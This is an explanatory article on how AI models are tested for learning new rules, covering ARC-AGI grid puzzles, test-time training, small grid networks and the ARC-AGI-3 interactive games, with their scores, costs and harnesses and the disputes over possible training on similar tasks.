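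The test is also famous, and the prompt used by Haznitrama and colleagues names it. A model can't have memorised the answers, since the cards and the feedback differ from run to run, but it may well have learned how to play from its training data. Hao and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation by turning the cards into alien planetary systems with different orbits, atmospheres and numbers of moons. Their models again did well with a chain of thought and badly without one. This shows that the models didn't depend on the familiar wording, but they may still have learned the strategy in training rather than worked it out for themselves, because the hidden structure was identical.

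It is also unclear how far the scores reflect general flexibility. Haznitrama and colleagues compared scores on the harder text version with scores on a separate test of how well models handle a change of task within a conversation. Across the ten models, the correlation was only 0.24 and not statistically significant, though ten models are too few to rule out a stronger one.

Hao and colleagues also tested the models with a less definite list of possible rules. Their usual prompt said that the rule would depend on number, colour or shape, and never on a combination of them. When they removed the statement about combinations, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6, GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 5.0 to 4.7. The actual rules were as simple as before, but the models could no longer exclude combinations such as colour and number. In a game without instructions,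 a player has to think of the possible rules as well as choose between them.

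## Grid puzzles: deliberation compared with retraining on each task

The prompt in the card-sorting tests listed nearly every rule that a player had to consider, but the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, come with no list of rules. A reasoning model works out the rule in its chain of thought, with its weights fixed, while other systems briefly train on the puzzle's few examples before they answer.

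### A puzzle with falling cells

In a made-up puzzle, 0 is an empty cell, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The solver sees two examples and has to produce the output for a new grid.

| | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | New input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 |
| Middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 6 0 0 | 0 6 3 |
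| Bottom row | 0 0 6 | 0 3 6 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

In the first example, the green cell moves down two rows and the magenta cell stays put, so a solver might guess that green cells move down two rows. The second example rules this out, because green moves only one row there and magenta moves as well. Both examples fit if coloured cells fall until they reach the floor or land on another cell. In the new grid, the magenta cell falls to the bottom of the middle column, the green cell above it lands on it, and the other green cell falls to the bottom of the right column. The rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are 0 0 0, 0 3 0 and 0 6 3.

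Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, usually with about three examples. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format, but its rules have more steps and often depend on context. In an ARC-AGI-2 version of the falling-cells puzzle, a blue cell in one corner might show which way the others fall, and cells that end up touching might then change colour. People need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, ten times as long as for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average tester scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, although at least two people solved each puzzle.

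The examples also let a solver check its own work, which makes grid puzzles unusually well suited to repeated attempts. The models that Huang and colleagues asked to correct themselves had nothing to compare their answers with, but here a solver can apply a guessed rule to the example inputs and see whether it produces the example outputs. Suppose 5% of a model's guesses are right, a right rule always passes this check, and a wrong one passes 2% of the time. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the rule the model finally accepts is right about 72% of the time.

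### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles around the definition of intelligence in his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and the experience it has had since. If two students get the same mark on a test, but one has practised a thousand similar questions and the other has seen three, the second is more intelligent by this definition.

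The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, simple geometry and counting, most of which children have by the age of four. They were designed so that no one could prepare for a particular puzzle. By Chollet's definition, though, a score means little unless we know what the system was trained on beforehand, and we mostly don't know this for commercial models.

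### From a few per cent to over 90%

GPT-3 solved no ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The winner of a 2020 competition had already solved about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest models that answer without a long chain of thought still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

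In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at an estimated $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost roughly $5.

Total tokens divided by the number of samples comes to about 56,000 in both settings, so the extra money bought about 170 times as many samples of about the same length. The additional 12 points therefore came from more attempts and some way of choosing among them, not from longer reasoning. The lower score is a better guide to what a single line of reasoning could do, although it also draws on six samples.

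Chollet proposed that earlier models retrieve a stored procedure that fits the prompt and apply it, while o3 searches through many possible chains of thought to combine known procedures into a new one. He called this speculation, since OpenAI had not described how o3 worked. An important qualification is that OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

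ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and that May the best reasoning models solved only about 3% of it. The table shows later results. Its figures come from Vahdati and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists verified scores without costs.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
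| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness from Poetiq | 54% | $31 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Not listed |

Poetiq's harness is what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. In one common kind, a model writes many candidate rules or programs, the harness tests them on the puzzle's examples, and the model revises them based on the results. Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points but multiplied the cost by about 38.

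The cost of attempting ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell quickly. About a year after o3, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% for $1.88. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the fall since o3 largely to running fewer attempts in parallel. Longer reasoning has diminishing returns. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, each model's scores typically level off as its reasoning budget grows. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro needed 96.

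### Training on a single puzzle

A puzzle's examples can also serve as training data. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues describe the procedure in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They first fine-tuned Llama models on artificial grid puzzles, so the models already knew the format. For each test puzzle, the system then did the following:

1. It made practice problems by hiding one example's output and using the other examples as the guide. With the falling cells, the model would have to complete example 2 after seeing example 1, and then the other way round.
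2. It made more practice problems by turning, flipping and recolouring the whole puzzle. After a quarter turn the cells fall sideways, but they do so in every grid, so there is still a consistent rule to learn. The limit was 250 practice problems per puzzle.
3. It trained on these problems for a few steps. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights alone.
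4. It answered the real question in several turned and flipped versions, turned the answers back, and submitted the two that won a vote.
5. It discarded the adapter and began the next puzzle from the original weights.

If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the practice problems and $\mathcal{L}$ for the model's error in predicting an output, then the third step moves the weights towards

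$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(d;\theta)$$

Training on each puzzle raised the score of a Llama model with 1 billion weights from 5% to 29% on 80 of the public test puzzles. It raised the score of one with 8 billion from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.5% on the full set and o1-preview scored 21%, so a small model that trained on each puzzle did better than much larger models that reasoned about it.

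Some of this gain comes from the vote among altered versions rather than from changing the weights. *arc tiny transformer models*, a collection of small networks trained on grids, shows a similar jump that also combines the two methods. Its network with 50 million weights scored 9.0% without test-time training, and 47.75% with test-time training and a choice among 128 answers to altered versions. Still, the practice problems clearly mattered. When Akyürek and colleagues left out the turned, flipped and recoloured ones, the smaller Llama solved 55% fewer puzzles. It solved 24% fewer when it used one adapter for all the puzzles instead of a fresh one for each.

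Their system, combined with one that writes programs, scored about 62% on the public puzzles but only 47.5% on unpublished ones. The researchers suspect that the unpublished puzzles differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that Llama may have been trained on the public puzzles.

Training at test time helped less when a task needed explicit calculation. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, training on ten examples per task raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. But on Boolean expressions, where the solver has to combine true and false values step by step, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

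Test-time training dominated the ARC Prize competitions, which strictly limit the computing entrants can use. In 2024, the best open-source entry reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2025, the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, and a team from NVIDIA won with 24.03%, using a model with 4 billion weights, many artificial puzzles and test-time training. The second and third teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. Nobody has won the grand prize for reaching 85%.

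### Whether only a change of weights is real learning

These results appear to support some researchers' view that a system with fixed weights can't really learn. The Llama models had the same examples in their input in both conditions, but used them much better after training on them.

A stronger argument comes from networks with no earlier training. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) tests two designs on the 400 public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. VARC has 18 million weights and treats each puzzle as an image-processing problem, while TRM has 7 million and repeatedly revises its answer. When the networks started from random weights for every puzzle and trained only on altered versions of that puzzle's examples, VARC solved up to 35.5% of the puzzles and TRM up to 19.6%. Training beforehand on other ARC puzzles raised these figures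 to 40.0% and 37.5%.

A network that starts with random weights has no stored knowledge, so when it solves a puzzle it must have learned the rule from the examples, with some help from its design. This is a very clear case of learning an unfamiliar rule, but the learning is slow. At the larger training budget, VARC trained about 100,000 times on each example in its various forms, and needed about half an hour on a data-centre GPU for a puzzle that takes a person 30 seconds. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck found that more training on each puzzle helped in every comparison. They ran each configuration only once, but most gains from the larger budget were several points.

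Reasoning models have scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 with fixed weights, far above any system that trains on each puzzle, so solving these puzzles doesn't require changing the weights. It is harder to say whether reasoning is the better method, because the two approaches have been tested with very different resources. The winning 2025 entry spent $0.20 per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think spent about 68 times as much and is presumably a far larger model. The Llama models also wrote no chain of thought, so their results compare training on the examples with reading them, not with reasoning about them. A fair test would give one model the same budget for each method, and none of these experiments does that.

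Whether either method counts as learning also depends on whether learning has to last. Richard Sutton has lasting learning in mind when he says that language models can't learn on the job, since a person who does so still has the skill the next day. Neither method meets that standard, because a test-time-trained model usually loses its adapter after answering and a reasoning model loses its chain of thought when the conversation ends. But if learning only has to improve performance on the current task, a chain of thought that derives the right rule from three examples seems to qualify as well as an adapter does.

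### Small networks trained on grids alone

Small networks trained only on grids have done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. They don't write out their reasoning, so their scores give some idea of how well a system can do through training on this one kind of puzzle alone.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the most successful of these models. Researchers at the information technology company trained a transformer with 75 million weights from scratch on ARC data, giving it the row and column of every cell. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one GPU. On ARC-AGI-2, the same approach scored about 17%, or 22% with eight networks combined.

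The training data included the test puzzles' example pairs but not their hidden answers. The original TRM and related networks use the examples in the same way. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that these networks don't read a puzzle's examples when they answer, because each example has already served as a separate training item. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a developer writing as mvakde describes a small transformer that also trains on all the puzzles together. The network in *BDH-CQ* (2026) instead trains on ARC-style data in advance, then reads each new puzzle's examples with its weights fixed.

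| Network | Number of weights | Use of the test puzzles' examples | Score on public ARC-AGI-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Trains on one puzzle from random weights | 20% |
| VARC, no earlier training | 18 million | Trains on one puzzle from random weights | 35.5% |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | Reads them with fixed weights | 29.5% |
| mvakde's transformer | Not stated | Trains on all puzzles together | 44% |
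| TRM, original version | 7 million | Trains on all puzzles together | 45% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | Trains on all puzzles together | About 76% |

mvakde argues that TRM's 7 million leaves out 100 million or more weights that store information about individual puzzles. TRM's successors have improved only a little, with *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reporting 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

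The three highest scores in the table all come from networks that trained on many puzzles together. When mvakde trained the transformer on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. Training on other puzzles evidently helped a lot, but this comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the other test puzzles or from the ordinary training set. mvakde denies that this is training on the test, since the network never sees the hidden answers, and that seems fair as a matter of rules. But someone facing an unfamiliar task at work doesn't usually have several hundred related tasks to practise on first.

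Most of these scores come from the public puzzles, whose answers are online and which developers can use to tune their designs. An exception is HRM, the network from which TRM developed, which scored 32% on unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM's special architecture made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Repeatedly revising its answers mattered much more.

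Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Its designers supplied the pattern-matchers that guide the search, and Chollet's definition discounts this sort of built-in knowledge.

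A narrow system with the right practice can solve about three-quarters of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so a high score there is no longer much evidence of general ability. This doesn't yet apply to ARC-AGI-2, where the narrow systems remain far behind. These results also don't show that reasoning models solve grid puzzles the way the narrow systems do.

### How much the training covered

Large models may also have had a lot of practice, as ARC Prize concluded partly from Gemini 3's use of the benchmark's colour code. Such practice could prepare a model even for secret puzzles. Suppose that every rule consists of three operations in order, chosen from a list of 100, which gives a million possible rules. A developer who generated three million puzzles at random would cover about 95% of those rules, and so about 95% of the rules in a secret test, without seeing any of its puzzles. Real ARC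 rules are more varied, but hand-made puzzles also tend to reuse the same ideas.

The colour code doesn't show that developers did this. Hundreds of ARC puzzles have been online since 2019, along with programs that display them, so a model could have picked up the code from ordinary web text. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much the extra practice raised the scores.

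mvakde offers a different argument. If training models to reason had given them a general ability to find rules, then models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 should have done well on ARC-AGI-2 immediately. Instead, scores fell to about 3% and climbed again over the following year, probably because developers produced more training data of the new kind. The fall is striking, but it exaggerates the problem. The o3 that scored 87.5% was a different model from the one that OpenAI later released, and it had a budget of thousands of dollars per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 is also much harder for people. General improvements in reasoning could have produced the same recovery, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

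New puzzles are a better test. *Continual-ARC* (2026) uses private rules produced in the style of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. On the rules modelled on ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 450 of 464 correctly (97%). On those modelled on ARC-AGI-1, GLM-5.3 Flash scored 26.5%, about the same as its 26.8% on comparable public puzzles, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 5.5%, compared with 8.5% on the public ones.

Claude's 97% can't come from memorised answers, because the puzzles did not exist when its training ended. The comparison for the two weaker models is less decisive, because the researchers had chosen the private rules to match the public puzzles in difficulty for other models. If those other models did better on the public puzzles because they had seen them, the matching would have favoured easier private rules and hidden part of that advantage. The new rules are also in the same style as the old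 ones, so the results don't rule out extensive practice on similar puzzles.

A correct grid may also come from a rule that works for one input and fails elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) tests this by setting five further exercises on the same rule: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4 at low effort produced the right grid 84.2% of the time but passed all five exercises only 46.6% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 89.1% and 58.2%.

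Much of the drop comes from having to get five things right instead of one. GPT-5.4 passed each of the five exercises 74% to 85% of the time, but would have passed all five only 34% of the time if its failures had been independent. Kimi K2.5 did better on each exercise than on producing the grid. But some of the drop probably reflects partial understanding, which a benchmark that grades only the final grid can't detect.

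A model that scores above 90% on unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can use a few examples to find a specific rule it has not seen before. In the terms used for the letter-string experiments, the combination is new even if its parts are familiar. The score doesn't measure how well the model would handle a new kind of task, because every puzzle has the same format and examples chosen by someone who knew the rule. The model also starts out with the information that there is a rule to find and what a correct answer looks like. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions.

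## Games without instructions

A player in ARC-AGI-3 starts with much less information than someone solving a grid puzzle. The screen shows 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five buttons, undo a move or click on a cell, but has to find out what these actions do. The player gets feedback about the goal only after finishing a level, when the next one appears.

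One of the public games, ls20, illustrates what a player has to learn. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version with eight levels. On the first level, the player moves with four direction buttons and has to use an object that changes the shape of a key, because the exit opens only for the right shape. The second level adds objects that top up a limited supply of moves. On the third, the key's colour matters too, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the board.

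According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each game has at least six levels and combines several mechanics. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels build on what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and reserved for ARC Prize's competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising the public ones shouldn't help much.

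The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this test, so it doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all.

### Counting moves against a human baseline

In 2025, ARC Prize ran a preview with six games and ranked entries mainly by how many levels they completed. Rudakov and colleagues showed that a program can complete many levels without understanding anything. Their program used no language model and no learning. It recorded every screen it reached and every action it tried there, then headed for the nearest untried action. In eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. In a comparison limited to 4,000 moves per game, the best language-model entry, built on GPT-4.1, completed five levels across the three private games,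 one fewer than random play.

The full benchmark therefore counts moves. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. For level $l$, let $a_l$ be the number of moves the model makes. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline, which is the number made by a middling performer among the people who finished that level (the third best of five, for example). The level score is

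$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The paper's text gives 115% as the highest possible level score, although 1.15 squared is about 132%.

Later levels carry more weight. If a game has $n$ levels and the model completes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

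The first term prevents a model from making up for unfinished levels by finishing others very fast. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose a model plays a game with five levels as follows:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 160 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
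| 4 | 4 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 1.6875/15, or 11.25%, for finishing three of the five levels. Matching the human baseline on all three would have earned 40%.

Because the formula squares efficiency, a model that finishes the same levels in half as many moves can quadruple its score. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves on a level as a human typically needs. Finishing at that limit would earn only about 4%.

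People don't score 100% under these rules either. The newsletter writer Alberto says in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but we should still expect one well below 100%, because an unfinished level scores zero and many people who finish a level need more moves than the baseline.

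### From 0.5% to 99.9%

These are the main verified scores on the semi-private games:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.5% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

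With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations.

The lowest scores are too small and too sensitive to the method to rank models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch. By April, ARC Prize had changed the human baseline from the second-best of ten people to a mid-ranked one, and Opus 4.6 led Gemini, 0.50% to 0.40%. The easier baseline can't fully explain the changes, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced both Opus 4.8's record and a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. Retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so ARC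 Prize left their scores unchanged.

These changes are small compared with the rise that followed, but the squaring makes that rise look steeper. Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the squaring, a model could make a similar gain by finishing the same levels in half the moves. However, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had completed before, so its higher score did not come only from using fewer moves. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at the High setting because it had little time.

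OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark. That seems right when the model uses the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level. Astra can reach 99.9% despite the other 4% of levels because extra credit on one level can offset a shortfall on another in the same game.

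"Efficient" here refers only to the number of moves. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to at most about $21 per game.

### Right observations, wrong rules

In the spring, models still scored below 1%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why. The foundation reviewed 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. Coding agents compared each run with a correct strategy for the game, and people checked the findings.

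The models usually identified what their actions did. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. But it never combined the two into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it to reproduce the target pattern, and it scored 0%.

Both models also kept mistaking the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the changing key, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and spent its moves testing things that would have made sense there. Models made a similar mistake on the altered puzzles, where they ignored a condition in the prompt and went back to the usual solution. The games came with no such condition, so only their responses to the models' moves could reveal the mistake.

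Winning a level could also mislead a model. In another game, ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 moves. The second level required pushing and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 used the same rule to plan a click on each target, and it never recovered. A wrong rule can last a whole level in these games and seem confirmed by the win, whereas in card sorting every choice is marked right or wrong, so a wrong rule soon produces an error.

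Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory early and act on it, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but didn't commit to any of them. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then moved on to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its observations into a theory. Another possible cause is the official harness, which discarded OpenAI models' reasoning after every move. A model that keeps losing its reasoning may well keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing. The analysis of GPT-5.5 used a special mode that drew out more explicit descriptions, so it's hard to say how much the harness contributed.

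### Turning a game into equations

The later models often wrote the rules in symbols. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and set up equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's testers had not seen a model do before.

An example shows why this would help. Suppose a piece in column $x$ is mirrored across an axis in column $c$, so that its image is in column $2c - x$. With the axis in column 30 and the piece in column 12, the image is in column 48. If the image has to reach a marked cell in column 40, the player can calculate that the piece must go to column 20. If the axis can move as well, the player can instead leave the piece where it is and move the axis to column 26.

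An equation like this makes a specific prediction about the next screen, so a wrong equation shows up quickly. It can also be adapted to a new mechanic by replacing a fixed number with a variable. Opus 4.7 discovered the movable axis in ar25 at its 227th move, but then made up rules about punching holes and flipping pieces.

Astra went further and wrote compact sets of logical rules in its own shorthand. A player with correct rules can test plans in its reasoning without using up moves, and Astra's low move counts are consistent with this. The written rules might not be what guided its play, but a model working from wrong rules would probably have wasted more moves.

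### Keeping conclusions from one move to the next

To notice that a push has failed, a player needs some record of what it expected the push to do. The official harness erased much of that record for GPT-5.6 Sol. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the harness's limit of 175,000 characters left room for at most 42 screens, even at one character per cell. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33, another public game. On a level that long, the model could no longer see its first moves by the time a person would have finished.

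OpenAI's harness, which kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With this harness, the model also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the official harness.

Astra's results show a similar effect on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
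| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, a higher reasoning setting raised the score considerably and lowered the cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, the setting hardly mattered, though scores above 98% leave little room for improvement. More reasoning per move probably helps most when the model has to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

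Live Science reports that outside researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That description doesn't fit the Provider Adapter very well, because the adapter preserves what the model has worked out and adds no information about the games. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, made a similar distinction when he responded to OpenAI's July result. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that allowing these settings may mean different companies' models aren't compared on equal terms, and he asks testers to report settings and costs clearly.

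The 62.7% score is the better one to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%, although even that comparison is imperfect. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's earlier model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. The 99.9% score is more informative about adaptation, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago and would also do worse if they retained only a few notes after each move.

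### Harnesses that supply a method

Some harnesses also organise how the model plays. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built one that let a model write Python code to search its record of past moves and screens. The team developed it on three public games and solved all of them with about as many moves as people needed. The foundation then tried it on the other public games, which the team had not seen. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

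*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the models could read the screens well enough and that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The 97.1% supports the first conclusion, at least for TR87. The second is less secure because TR87 isn't among the three games the paper lists as development targets, although The Decoder calls it a known game. If the list is complete, the harness carried over to one unseen game and failed on another, which shows unreliable transfer rather than none.

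A later harness, Schema, has a model write a game's rules as a program, check them against everything it has seen, and plan its moves inside the program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness. They also report about 99% for a combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, another Anthropic model.

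These scores are self-reported, and the method favours high ones. If a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger setting or another model and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games in advance, and the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Still, a jump from 13% to 95% with the same model is too large for reruns alone to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had most of the skills these games require but didn't use them in an organised way.

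It's harder to say which part of such a harness matters. Rodionov (2026) points out that his earlier agent wrote rules as code, simplified them regularly and checked that they reproduced every past observation, so its score couldn't show which of these features helped. His follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compares four agents, starting with one that keeps only written notes and adding the features in stages.

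Schema's method of writing down a rule, testing it and planning with it would be sensible for almost any task, not just these games. Astra did something similar without being told to. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that models would absorb the most general ideas from harnesses, as they had absorbed chain-of-thought prompting. Astra's play suggests that models can learn such a method in training and then use it on games they haven't seen, though it doesn't show how Astra came to play this way.

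### The dispute over Opus 5

ARC Prize credited Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning, which allowed more independent exploration and planning. Fable-class models scored around 20%. Opus 5 had less of an advantage on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, according to The Decoder. It scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

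In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having trained on games of this genre, though he acknowledged that they couldn't show what data Anthropic had used.

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results didn't rule out broader gains in reasoning. A puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and a lower score on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while scoring far lower overall. Since Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, he wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

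Ning then clarified that Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, though they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3. He expected interactive puzzles to develop as coding had, where developers first trained for a few prominent benchmarks and models learned to handle a wider range of work as researchers added harder and more varied cases.

### Broader reasoning or practice on similar games

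After this exchange, Ning and Kamradt mainly disagree about how much of the gain is general. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, so the evidence has to come from how Opus 5 plays.

Opus 5 almost certainly hadn't memorised the public games. After its test, models using the official harness had completed only six of the 25, and Opus 5 was the first to complete five of those. A model trained to repeat known solutions should have finished nearly all 25.

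Training on similar games is more plausible, and the foundation already suspected something similar with its grid puzzles. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark became public. But ARC Prize had released three games in the 2025 preview, so developers of earlier models also had some chance to prepare. The timing is consistent with targeted training but is not strong evidence for it.

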